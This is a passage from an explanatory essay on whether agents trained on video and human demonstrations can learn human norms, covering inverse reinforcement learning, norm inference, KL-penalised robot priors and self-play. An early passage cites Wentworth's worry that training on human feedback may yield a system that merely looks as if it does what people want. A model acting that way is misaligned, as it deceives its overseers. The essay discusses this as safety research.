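| Concept | What video shows | What it leaves out | Likely to form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, distress | Falls, wounds, crying | Hidden pain | Yes |
| Helping, hindering | Movements that make someone's goal easier or harder | The motive | Yes, though it may not be prominent |
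| Ownership | Who uses a thing, and who objects when it goes | Sales, loans, inheritance | Partly |
| False belief, deception | People searching in the wrong place | What someone said or thought | Doubtful |
| Consent | Nods, reluctance, pulling away | What the person knew and agreed to | Only the visible part |
| Promises, rights | Some later behavior | The words that created them | Unlikely |

An agent with only the first two could still avoid much harm, but it might break a promise on someone's behalf without representing that anything had gone wrong.

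An agent that has every concept in the table might still not care about any of them, just as a con artist can understand honesty without valuing it. In a comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader attributes the difference between understanding and caring to instincts, which determine what people want, while concepts determine how they categorize the world.

Wentworth makes the same point about prediction. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but a programmer would still have to find them before making them an objective. Even if a network has a simple representation of human values, later training has to connect its behavior to that representation. Wentworth imagines doing this with noisy human feedback, which would have to be good enough for the system to learn that human values explain it, but not so detailed that the system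 does better by predicting what the raters will approve. He gave this a 10 to 20% chance of working if the simple representation exists, and about 10% overall. He thought the most likely failure was that the system would learn to look as if it were doing what people want.

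## What watching behavior can and cannot reveal about norms

Even if a video-trained agent forms concepts such as harm and ownership, it still has to learn which acts people allow. Behavior is an uncertain guide, because what people do, what they approve of and what they would punish often differ. On many motorways, for example, most drivers go slightly over the speed limit, but most of them probably think there should be a limit, and the police stop only those who go much faster. A camera on a bridge can measure everyone's speed and may sometimes record the police pulling someone over, but it can't record what drivers think of the limit. Someone who learned the rules from the speeds alone would put the limit too high, or conclude that driving at the usual speed was just a habit.

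### Working backward from behavior to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard way to infer what people want from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function *R(s, a)*, which gives a number for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and searches for the policy that earns the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The program that inferred each shape's preferred object in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark did this on a small scale, and some robot researchers now train reward models on video of people. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery,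 and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They found that behavior alone does not determine the reward, since any behavior is optimal if the reward is always zero. They proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but not necessarily the right one.

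Many later methods assume that people choose noisily, taking better actions more often than worse ones. That gets rid of the zero reward, because someone who cared about nothing would act at random. But a good deal of ambiguity remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that if a noisy agent follows policy π, an observer can pick any function *v* and the reward

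$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

will produce exactly that policy. Here *T* is the probability that action *a* leads from situation *s* to *s′*, λ measures how noisy the choices are, γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step compared with this one, and *v(s)* is how good it is to be in situation *s*. The observer can choose *v* freely, so there is one unknown number for each situation. With 100 situations and four actions in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers, and behavior pins down only 300 of them.

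An observer often can't tell whether people value what they are doing or what it leads to. Someone queueing for ice cream may want the ice cream or may enjoy queueing. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that a cleverer method wouldn't help, because a reward for getting ice cream and a reward for queueing would produce the same data.

Watching people in different environments helps reveal what they value. If a queue breaks up when the ice-cream seller leaves, people probably weren't queueing for its own sake. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. Cao and colleagues found that the reward can be recovered up to a constant from behavior in two sufficiently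 different environments, or from behavior at two different levels of patience in the same environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports that a single environment is often not enough, and that a reward learned in one can fail in others.

The proofs assume that the same reward is at work in every environment. Internet video shows people in an enormous range of situations, but they are different people who want different things, so it doesn't meet this assumption.

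Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by fixing the value of one action. In a study of serialized fiction described by Rawat and Rust, researchers assumed that quitting a story is worth zero. This let them separate readers' enjoyment of one chapter from their hopes for the next. A neutral action is harder to find when studying norms, because walking away can itself be seriously wrong, as it is when a child is drowning.

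### The same behavior with opposite goals

All of this assumes that the observer knows roughly how rational people are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which here means everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. The person's behavior is then π = *p(R)*. For any planner there is an opposite one, −*p*, which responds to each reward the way *p* would respond to its negative. It follows that

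$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

A woman who pulls a child back from a busy road may want the child to be safe and act sensibly on that wish. She could also want the child to be hurt and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve that. More footage can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same behavior in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when several fit the same behavior, does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the predicted behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to that length. Some absurd explanations are even among the simplest available, such as one in which the reward is zero and the planner ignores it and just carries out the observed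 behavior.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their argument is mostly qualitative. But even if a sensible explanation were short, its negative would be about as short.

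An agent that relied on behavior alone could therefore do a lot of damage. Regret is the gap between what an agent achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever policy the agent follows, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward that fits the observed behavior.

We can rule out −*R* if we assume that people are not anti-rational, meaning that they usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, and they hope that a few such assumptions will make it possible to infer the rest from data. But they argue that the assumptions themselves can't come from the data, and they connect this to David Hume's argument that you can't derive what ought to be from what is.

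Rough assumptions also cause errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that most methods assume people discount the future at a steady rate and are neutral about risk, but psychologists have found that neither is generally true. One study it reviews confirmed that a wrong model of human behavior can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the model improved. In another, researchers tried to learn people's biases from data and ran into significant practical difficulties.

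So ordinary mistakes about human weakness are a practical threat, while −*R* is not much of one. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. A language model can learn some of these assumptions from the many passages in which people explain each other's mistakes, such as a story about someone who meant to save money but couldn't resist a pair of shoes. A silent video of the purchase would not include that explanation.

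### Rules that nobody breaks

When everyone obeys a prohibition, an observer never sees the forbidden behavior. To detect the prohibition, the observer must notice that the behavior is missing, which requires an expectation of what people would otherwise do.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method. They start with a known reward, such as reaching a destination by a short route, and assume that people take a path ξ with probability

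$$P(\xi) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{R(\xi)}\;\mathbb{1}[\xi \text{ breaks no constraint}]$$

The last factor is 1 if the path is allowed and 0 otherwise, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. If many people were expected to take a path and nobody did, banning it makes the paths they did take more probable. So the method looks for the constraint that bans the largest share of the expected behavior without banning anything people actually did. It adds constraints one at a time and stops when the next one would explain little more. Without a limit like this, it would ban everything that didn't appear in the data.

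Scobee and Sastry tested the method on people walking across a floor. They learned the reward from walks across the empty space, then added an obstacle and recorded 16 volunteers. The method inferred from the paths alone that something was blocking the middle of the floor, but it also marked three free spots as blocked. In a simulated test, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so that move would have been rare even without the ban.

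However, a constraint inferred from behavior may reflect a physical limit rather than a norm. In one of Scobee and Sastry's examples, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates hard because its engine is too weak. Their method treats both as constraints, since both explain why certain behavior never appears. A robot with a more powerful engine would need to distinguish between them, because only the speed limit would still apply.

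The method also has to take the reward as given. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of wants and constraints can account for the same behavior. Suppose an unlocked bicycle stands outside a shop, and 100 clips each show someone walking past without taking it. There are three possible explanations: anyone may take it and some people want to, people want it but taking it is forbidden, or nobody wants it. If one passer-by in ten would take a bicycle that was free to take, the chance that 100 in a row would leave it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so the clips practically rule out the first explanation. But the other two both predict that nobody takes the bicycle, so no number of such clips would change their relative odds.

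Now add one clip in which someone rides off on the bicycle and people shout at the thief. Suppose this clip is 20 times likelier if taking the bicycle is forbidden than if nobody wants it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{clip})}{P(\text{unwanted} \mid \text{clip})} = 20 \times \frac{1}{1} = 20$$

Even odds have become 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Scobee and Sastry's method would give the opposite result, because it can learn a rule only if every demonstration follows it. A single theft would therefore rule out the ban. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

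The strength of the clip as evidence of a norm also depends on who shouts. If only the owner shouts, the clip may show only that the owner wants the bicycle back. Shouting from a stranger with no stake in the bicycle is better evidence of a shared rule. The observer also has to recognize the shouting as condemnation rather than encouragement, which requires some of the social perception that video models are still weak at.

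### Learning norms by watching

Young children infer rules from far less evidence than this. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), an adult did something pointless in front of a three-year-old, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. A puppet then did the same task slightly differently, and the researchers recorded whether the child protested, for instance by telling the puppet it was doing it wrong. Each child saw four such tasks. In one experiment, the adult took the objects from her own bag. In the other, they were junk from a trash bag, so nothing suggested a proper way to use them. Each experiment had 48 children, and the table shows the average number of tasks in which a child protested.

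| What the adult did | Objects from her own bag | Junk from a trash bag |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the child the action | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Acted deliberately without addressing the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Did the same thing by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The difference between the first two rows was small enough to be chance, so the children apparently didn't need a lesson to infer a norm. They did need the action to be deliberate. An earlier experiment, *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011), produced similar evidence.

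These results don't show that watching reveals norms, because there was no norm behind the action the children watched. The adult had apparently made it up on the spot, and as Schmidt and colleagues point out, the rule could only have come from the children. The children seem to have a strong tendency to treat deliberate acts as the way things are done, and nothing in video prediction obviously creates such a tendency. They had also had three years of adults telling them what to do. Even so, most of the time they didn't protest when someone broke the supposed rule, perhaps because some were shy.

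A programmer can build in a similar tendency. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), simulated agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as staying away from apples in someone else's territory. A newcomer assumed that everyone shared some set of norms and considered 68 candidates. Each time it saw another agent take an action *a* in situation *s*, it updated its belief in each candidate ν:

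$$P(\nu \mid s, a) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s, \nu)\,P(\nu)$$

Here π(*a* | *s*, ν) is the probability that an agent would take this action if it obeyed the norm and otherwise pursued its own interests. An agent that walks around a nearby apple in foreign territory is behaving oddly unless there is a rule against taking it. The newcomer can infer the rule because it knows that everyone likes apples, so it can rule out the explanation that caused trouble with the bicycle, that the object was simply unwanted.

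The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, while methods that learn norms by trial and error need millions. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. When just one norm was in force, only 6% were. Some of the false norms overlapped with true ones. Others were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". In one case, the cleaners didn't let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the agents never moved around when it was that dirty, and the newcomer sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden at such times. Real footage must contain many similar cases. For example, hardly anyone swims in a town fountain in January, whether or not a rule forbids it.

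The newcomer also made the opposite mistake, taking a duty that was hard to fulfill for one that didn't exist. One norm obliged a farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to run after the cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4.

Learning the norms wouldn't by itself have made the newcomer obey them, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan subtracted a penalty from its reward for each violation. The penalty was proportional to how strongly the newcomer believed the norm was in force.

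These agents did not punish one another. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that punishment would provide evidence that a norm exists and give agents a reason to follow it. Even without punishment, a group of three agents that started with no established norms came to agree on some. Each agent tried out rules it thought might be in force, and the others took its behavior as evidence that those rules existed. Many of the rules they settled on were useless, or "silly", probably because the agents were built with an aversion to breaking rules, so they kept following any rule once they believed in it.

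People also have many arbitrary rules, which are harder to infer than useful ones. An agent that knows theft upsets people might guess there is a rule against it, but nothing about a fork suggests that it belongs to the left of the plate. An observer can learn such rules only by seeing what people regularly do and what happens when someone does otherwise.

### What cameras record and omit

Internet video is a biased sample of what happens when people follow or break rules. Tutorials, which V-JEPA 2 trained on heavily, typically show one person doing a task correctly, often with the mistakes edited out. Other people upload whatever is unusual or entertaining, so a fight over a place in a queue is more likely to end up online than an ordinary queue.

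Staged scenes weaken the evidence further. Suppose 20 clips in 10,000 show people shouting at a real bicycle thief if taking the bicycle is forbidden, and only 1 in 10,000 if nobody wants it, which gives the ratio of 20 used above. If we add 10 staged clips per 10,000 that look the same and would exist under either hypothesis, the ratio falls to 30/11, or about 2.7, so one clip moves even odds to less than 3 to 1. This is probably too pessimistic, because actors and scriptwriters borrow from real norms, and a good model might recognize acting. But fiction also has its own conventions. For example, audiences accept a hero who steals a car to chase a villain, and the story rarely shows what happens to the car's owner.

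Cameras are rare in many of the settings where norms matter most, such as bedrooms, doctors' offices and family arguments about money. Some duties, such as confidentiality, would be invisible even with a camera in every room, since a doctor who is keeping a patient's secret looks the same as one who has no secret to keep.

Video also mostly leaves out people's reasons. If a woman lets a man go ahead of her in a queue, he may be ill, he may have been there earlier, or she may be waiting for a friend. An apology would be especially useful to an observer because it shows that the person who broke a rule accepts it, but without sound it usually looks like two people talking. Punishment also tends to come late. A court may fine a bicycle thief months after the theft, in another building, and a model that trains on clips a few seconds long cannot connect the fine to the theft.

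Rules also vary from place to place. In some countries guests take off their shoes at the door, and in others this would seem odd. A model that pooled all its footage might learn a weak rule that nobody holds. It could do better by learning which surroundings go with which rule, but only if it had enough video from each place, and people in some places upload far more than people in others. Examples are also scarce for rules that apply only to certain roles. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation, agents passed down a ban on overpicking apples even when each of them lived for only 50 steps. Duties that belonged to one role died out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because newcomers had so few examples to watch.

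Culture also affects how people interpret behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. An agent's designers would have to decide whose explanations to use.

### Where text helps and where it misleads

An agent can learn from one written sentence that taking someone else's bicycle is forbidden, which it could not learn from a million clips of an untouched bicycle. Laws state that theft is a crime, court judgments give reasons and exceptions, and advice columns discuss apologies, secrets and money. People also write about rules that hardly anyone breaks and about situations that have never occurred.

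What people write may not match what they do. Someone who had only read the highway code would expect drivers to stay below the speed limit, but many don't. People condemn lying in general and then tell a friend that a bad haircut looks good. They are also more likely to write about conduct that outrages them than about conduct they tolerate, so a model trained on text may overestimate how strictly people enforce their rules. Video helps correct this because it shows which rules people keep when keeping them is inconvenient.

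Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to text, since writing is behavior. A person who writes that theft is wrong may believe it or may want to look respectable. Readers have to assume that people mostly mean what they write, and they can't get that assumption from the text alone, just as they can't get the assumption of rationality from video. But a reader can learn much more by assuming sincerity than by assuming rationality, because people have written down their judgments on almost everything.

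Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest combining text with observation. A language model could supply the initial beliefs about which norms are likely, replacing their list of 68 candidate norms, and observation could then show which norms people follow. A language model could also judge whether a given act complies with a norm, and researchers have begun to test vision-language models on questions about norms in video. An agent built this way would get its first idea of right and wrong from text, even if it learned everything else from a camera.

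## Human demonstrations and videos as a starting point for robot behavior

An agent may not need to work out people's norms if it copies people who already follow them. Developers first train many robots on recordings of people, mainly because this makes training faster. Whether a robot learns the norms along with the skills depends on what the recordings contain and how much later training changes its behavior.

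### From copying to reward

The simplest way to copy people is behavior cloning. Developers collect recordings that pair each observation *o* with the action *a* the person took, and train a policy to give those actions a high probability:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

This is next-token prediction with actions in place of words. A cloned policy rarely does better than the people it copies, so developers often improve it with reinforcement learning. The cloned policy, written π₀, then becomes a behavior prior. Training starts from it, and a penalty discourages the new policy π from moving too far away. In a situation *s*, training looks for the policy that maximizes

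$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)\;-\;\lambda \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

*Q(s, a)* is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action *a*. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies match and grows as they differ more. The developers choose λ, the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. Treat each probability as a variable, require them to add up to one, and set the derivative to zero. The logarithm of π then equals the logarithm of π₀ plus *Q*/λ plus a constant, so

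$$\pi(a \mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a \mid s)\,e^{\,Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

The formula still holds over many steps, provided *Q* also includes the penalties at later steps. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory papers from 2005 and 2007, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. The same mathematics therefore describes how much of a text value prior survives reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

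Suppose a delivery robot is behind a woman walking slowly down a narrow corridor. In the recordings, people stayed behind in 95% of such cases and squeezed past in 5%. Staying behind has a value of 1.0, and squeezing past has a value of 1.5 because the delivery arrives sooner. With λ = 1, the two actions get weights of 0.95 × e¹ ≈ 2.58 and 0.05 × e¹·⁵ ≈ 0.22, so the robot stays behind about 92% of the time.

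| Penalty strength | Robot stays behind |
|---|---|
| No reward training (the prior alone) | 95% |
| λ = 1 | 92% |
| λ = 0.17 | 50% |
| λ = 0.1 | 11% |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.1% |

The robot's prior stays considerate, but a weaker penalty lets a modest difference in reward outweigh it. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving λ, so developers could cause this without changing the penalty. They might also do it on purpose, because the average value the robot earns rises from 1.04 at λ = 1 to 1.44 at λ = 0.1, and a team that looked only at this number would prefer the less considerate robot.

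The prior protects best against actions that people almost never take, but it doesn't rule out even those. With λ = 0.1, the robot would choose an action 77% of the time if people take it once in a million times and its value is 1.5 higher than the alternative's. The planner in *Cosmos Policy* is limited more firmly, since it chooses only among movements that an imitation-trained policy proposes.

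### Learning Minecraft from video

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, tested a behavior prior on a large scale at OpenAI using Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. They first paid people to play while software recorded the screen, keypresses and mouse movements. They then trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer the player's actions from the video. The model predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly on new recordings.

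The team then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web. They kept about 70,000 hours that came from the mode in which players start with nothing and had no logos or pictures of the player's face. The inverse dynamics model labeled this footage with actions, and the team trained a policy with 500 million parameters to imitate the labeled play. The policy chopped down trees, hunted animals, swam and fought zombies. But it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

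This policy is one of the clearest examples of an agent with a human behavior prior but little exposure to text. Its only input was the screen, so the only words it received were those in the game and its menus.

For the reinforcement learning tests, the team used a version about half the size and rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent had ten minutes to make the pickaxe, which usually takes good human players more than 20.

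| Starting point | KL penalty | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Not applicable | Almost no reward, never reliably collected logs |
| Policy cloned from web video | Yes | Mined iron ore and built furnaces, but didn't smelt iron |
| Cloned policy, fine-tuned on early-game video | Yes | Diamonds in almost 20% of games, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| Cloned policy, fine-tuned on early-game video | No | Stalled at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

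The random network failed because the first reward was too hard to reach by accident. Collecting one log takes 60 attack presses in a row, even when the agent is facing a tree. People given the same goal found diamonds in 15% of games and made the pickaxe in 12%.

Baker and colleagues added the penalty to stop the agent from forgetting skills. Without it, the agent probably lost skills it would need later, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it was still learning to chop logs. A penalty helps because, under the formula, it keeps two actions of equal value at the odds they had in the prior, which could otherwise drift.

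Manners that earn no reward are like a skill the agent hasn't needed yet, so a KL penalty should help preserve them too. But unlike the skill, which eventually brings a reward, good manners may never bring one, and they may reduce the agent's reward every time. The experiment didn't measure any such behavior.

An agent trained to imitate Minecraft players picked up whatever the players in its data did. It found villages and took rare items from the chests there. After the researchers fine-tuned it on recordings of people building houses, it raided villages more often. Minecraft players raid villages all the time and presumably wouldn't raid a real one, but the video doesn't show that difference. The researchers warned that pretraining on internet data could lead to "emulating inappropriate behavior" in other domains.

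### Robots that learn from human video

Robot data is harder to collect than game footage because someone has to operate a robot for every hour of it. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a study in which people produced about 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands and 135 with a robot. Many teams now use egocentric video, recorded by a camera on the demonstrator's head.

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0.5, a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on an equal mix of robot recordings and human video. The human video totaled 14 hours across four tasks. In each task, people demonstrated something missing from the robot data, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or new objects. For one task, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons in no particular order, while the human video showed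 people sorting them by color.

The human video helped only if the policy had already trained on robot data from many places and tasks. As the robot data became more varied, the model's internal features for human and robot recordings began to overlap, which may be why the skills transferred.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia pretrained a policy on 20,854 hours of egocentric human video covering 6,015 tasks, then fine-tuned it on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task. The test tasks were rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. Performance rose steadily with the amount of human video and showed no sign of leveling off.

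Human video can be better than robot data for pretraining. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same model on 5,000 hours of either human video or robot data, then gave both versions the same robot training. The version pretrained on human video had a 52.5% higher success rate under familiar conditions and a 90% higher rate under unfamiliar ones. They attribute this to the greater variety in human video, since robots mostly repeat scripted tasks at fixed workstations.

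*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li et al., November 2026) extended this approach to 50,000 hours. The largest effort so far is DYNA-2, announced in August 2026, which Dyna Robotics pretrained on more than a million hours of human video, or about 170 years of waking life. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, reports that this stage used no robot footage. On one skill, turning a key in a lockbox, the success rate stayed at 0% with up to 100,000 hours of video and reached 90% with a million.

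| System | Change in human video | Robot test | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None to 3 hours | Tidy a spice rack in a new home | 32% → 71% |
| π0.5 | None to 3 hours | Tidy a dresser in a new home | 25% → 50% |
| π0.5 | None to 3 hours | Clear new objects from a table | 53% → 63% |
| π0.5 | None to 5 hours | Sort eggs by color | 57% → 78% |
| EgoScale | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Average completion of five tasks | 30% → 71% |
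| Open-HumanWAM | None to 50,000 hours | Four tasks with a changed tablecloth and lighting | 2.5% → 67.5% |
| DYNA-2 | 1,000 to 1 million hours | Average of 14 tasks | 20% → 53% |

The tests differ too much to compare the systems, but more human video helped in every row. It is less clear what video contributes by itself, because π0.5 and EgoScale build on vision-language models and the video for Open-HumanWAM comes with written descriptions. If one of these robots behaved considerately, it would be hard to tell whether it had learned this from watching people or from text.

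### Fitting human movements to a robot

A robot can't copy a hand directly if its own arm ends in three fingers or a two-jawed gripper. Developers therefore translate the video into movements that both bodies can make. In EgoScale, software first estimates the path of the camera and the positions of 21 points on each hand. If $W_t$ is the position and orientation of the wrist at time *t*, the model trains on the change since the start of a short sequence,

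$$\Delta W_t = W_0^{-1}\,W_t$$

so turning the head doesn't look like moving the arm. A second program finds joint angles that bring a 22-joint robot hand as close as possible to the human hand's pose. When the team left out the fingers and kept only the wrist, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

Grippers need less detail. Open-HumanWAM measures the distance *d* between the tips of the thumb and index finger and converts it into how far the gripper should open:

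$$g = \frac{d - d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}} - d_{\text{closed}}}$$

Kareer and colleagues found it too hard to estimate how open a person's hand was while it held something, so their policy learned arm movements from people and gripping from robots.

A small amount of matched data also helps. Zheng and colleagues recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in front of the same cameras. After training on these recordings, the robot folded a shirt in 88% of trials with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Versions that skipped either this training or the large-scale pretraining failed.

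Xiaomi (2026) collected 100,000 hours of demonstrations from people working with handheld grippers that record how they are moved. This avoids much of the translation from human to robot motion. But holding a gripper makes ordinary work harder, and *EgoStudy* (2026) notes that differences in how people and robots move can limit transfer even when hand tracking is accurate.

Translation also loses information that matters for treating people well. O’Shei (2026) points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that video of hands doesn't record force or touch. A nurse can take a patient's arm gently or roughly with nearly the same wrist movement. Open-HumanWAM also leaves out walking and head movements because they are irregular and mostly unrelated to the task. Its model also predicts future video, so it might predict that someone will step back to let a colleague pass, but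 the actions it outputs can't include that step. π0.5 does better here because its developers used the head camera to estimate how the demonstrators moved through the room.

### Skills and manners

Human video teaches robots how to move, and the egg-sorting result shows that it can also teach an arbitrary rule. Nothing about an egg determines which carton it belongs in, and the robot learned the convention from people who followed it. A robot might learn to hand over scissors handle first in the same way. *ActiveScale* (2026) adds that egocentric video shows where people look as they work, including how they move their heads to see around obstacles. A robot that copied this behavior might be more likely to notice someone standing nearby.

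However, none of the robot results above measures whether human video made a robot more careful around people, kept it at a comfortable distance or taught it when to hold back. The tests of π0.5 count completed tasks and correctly placed objects. EgoScale's scoring rules come closest to measuring care, because the robot loses a tenth of a point for slightly disturbing the cards as it puts one in its holder. In the syringe task, the robot earns points for picking up the syringe, aiming at each tube, moving the liquid and throwing the syringe away, but it loses none for where it points the syringe between those steps.

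Some care probably transfers, because behavior cloning copies the whole movement, including parts the task doesn't require. If people usually keep a full cup level and put plates down softly, a cloned policy will tend to do so too. Care that depends on someone else being there is less likely to transfer. Most demonstrations show a pair of hands and some objects, and Wei and colleagues found that video models learn little about how one person's movements depend on another's.

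More data could change this, since a habit such as slowing down near children might appear only with a very large amount of video, as turning the lockbox key did. But the added video would have to include more footage of people near children, and another million hours of people working alone would contain little of it.

The *HumanScale* comparison could be adapted to test this. Researchers could have a person reach into the workspace while each of the two versions of the model performs each task, and record how close the robot comes and how fast it is moving. The comparison would be imperfect because people also operated the robots in the robot data, but it would still show whether watching people directly adds anything.

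### What demonstrators rarely face

Most people in these recordings are doing routine work. *Egocentric-100K*, one of the largest public collections, has 100,405 hours of manual labor by 14,228 workers. In EgoScale's data, shops, fashion, repair services, and food and drink account for more than half the hours, while healthcare is among the many small categories. In Humaid's much smaller *EgoViz-120* (2026), 47% of the data shows people mopping floors.

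The people wearing Humaid's cameras are trained operators who agreed to the recording, and software blurred every face in the footage. The blurring protects privacy but also removes the winces and frowns that could show when someone had come too close.

Filtering can remove examples of restraint, because holding back often means keeping still, and robot developers treat stillness as wasted data. Open-HumanWAM checks hand movement in windows of about one second and discards any clip in which fewer than 70% of the windows show activity. If a cook stops for half a clip while a child runs past the stove, the filter discards that clip and keeps the ones of the cook chopping vegetables.

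Recordings also rarely show people facing temptation. A worker folding shirts in front of a camera has little to steal and a good reason to behave. In the corridor example, rudeness gained the robot only 0.5. If a shortcut were worth 6.0 and the considerate action still 1.0, the robot would choose the considerate action only 11% of the time, even with the strong penalty of λ = 1. To keep that figure at 92%, the prior would have to give the shortcut a probability of about 1 in 1,700. Some people are that reliable, but recordings can't show it if nobody in them faced a large temptation.

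Demonstrations of routine work may also leave out conflicts and emergencies. If a colleague collapsed, almost any cleaner would stop mopping and help. A policy cloned only from uneventful shifts has no example of this, so it might carry on mopping. Developers could stage a collapse and record how people respond, and they could act out arguments as well. Temptation is harder to stage because people who have agreed to be filmed resisting it aren't really tempted.

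## Agents trained with no human data

Developers have trained agents to act among others in board games and on simulated roads without any human demonstrations. These agents learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent practices with copies of itself, so the other players improve as it does. Comparing them with similar agents that did learn from people shows which norms came from the human data and which can arise without it.

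### Diplomacy without human games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Everyone writes orders secretly and reveals them at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including a rival's. Winning almost always takes cooperation, but in the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

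Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA with no human games at all. One of its neural networks estimates how good a position *s* is for each player, written *V(s)*. Another proposes promising orders, because a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations. On each turn, DORA looks one move ahead and searches for an equilibrium σ, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. It then updates its estimate:

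$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big)$$

Here *r* is the reward, *f(s, a)* is the position that follows when the players give orders *a* in position *s*, γ is the weight on future rewards, and α sets the size of the update. To find moves that the second network misses, DORA makes small changes to good orders and keeps the changed orders that do better.

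DORA played 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Its average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck.

The results were different in the seven-player game, where a player who ends with *C* supply centers scores *C*² divided by the sum of all seven players' squared counts. Equally good players therefore average one seventh, or 14.3%. A single DORA scored 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, and a single SearchBot scored 1.1% among six DORAs. When the team trained DORA twice from different random starting points, each version scored only 3 to 8% among six copies of the other.

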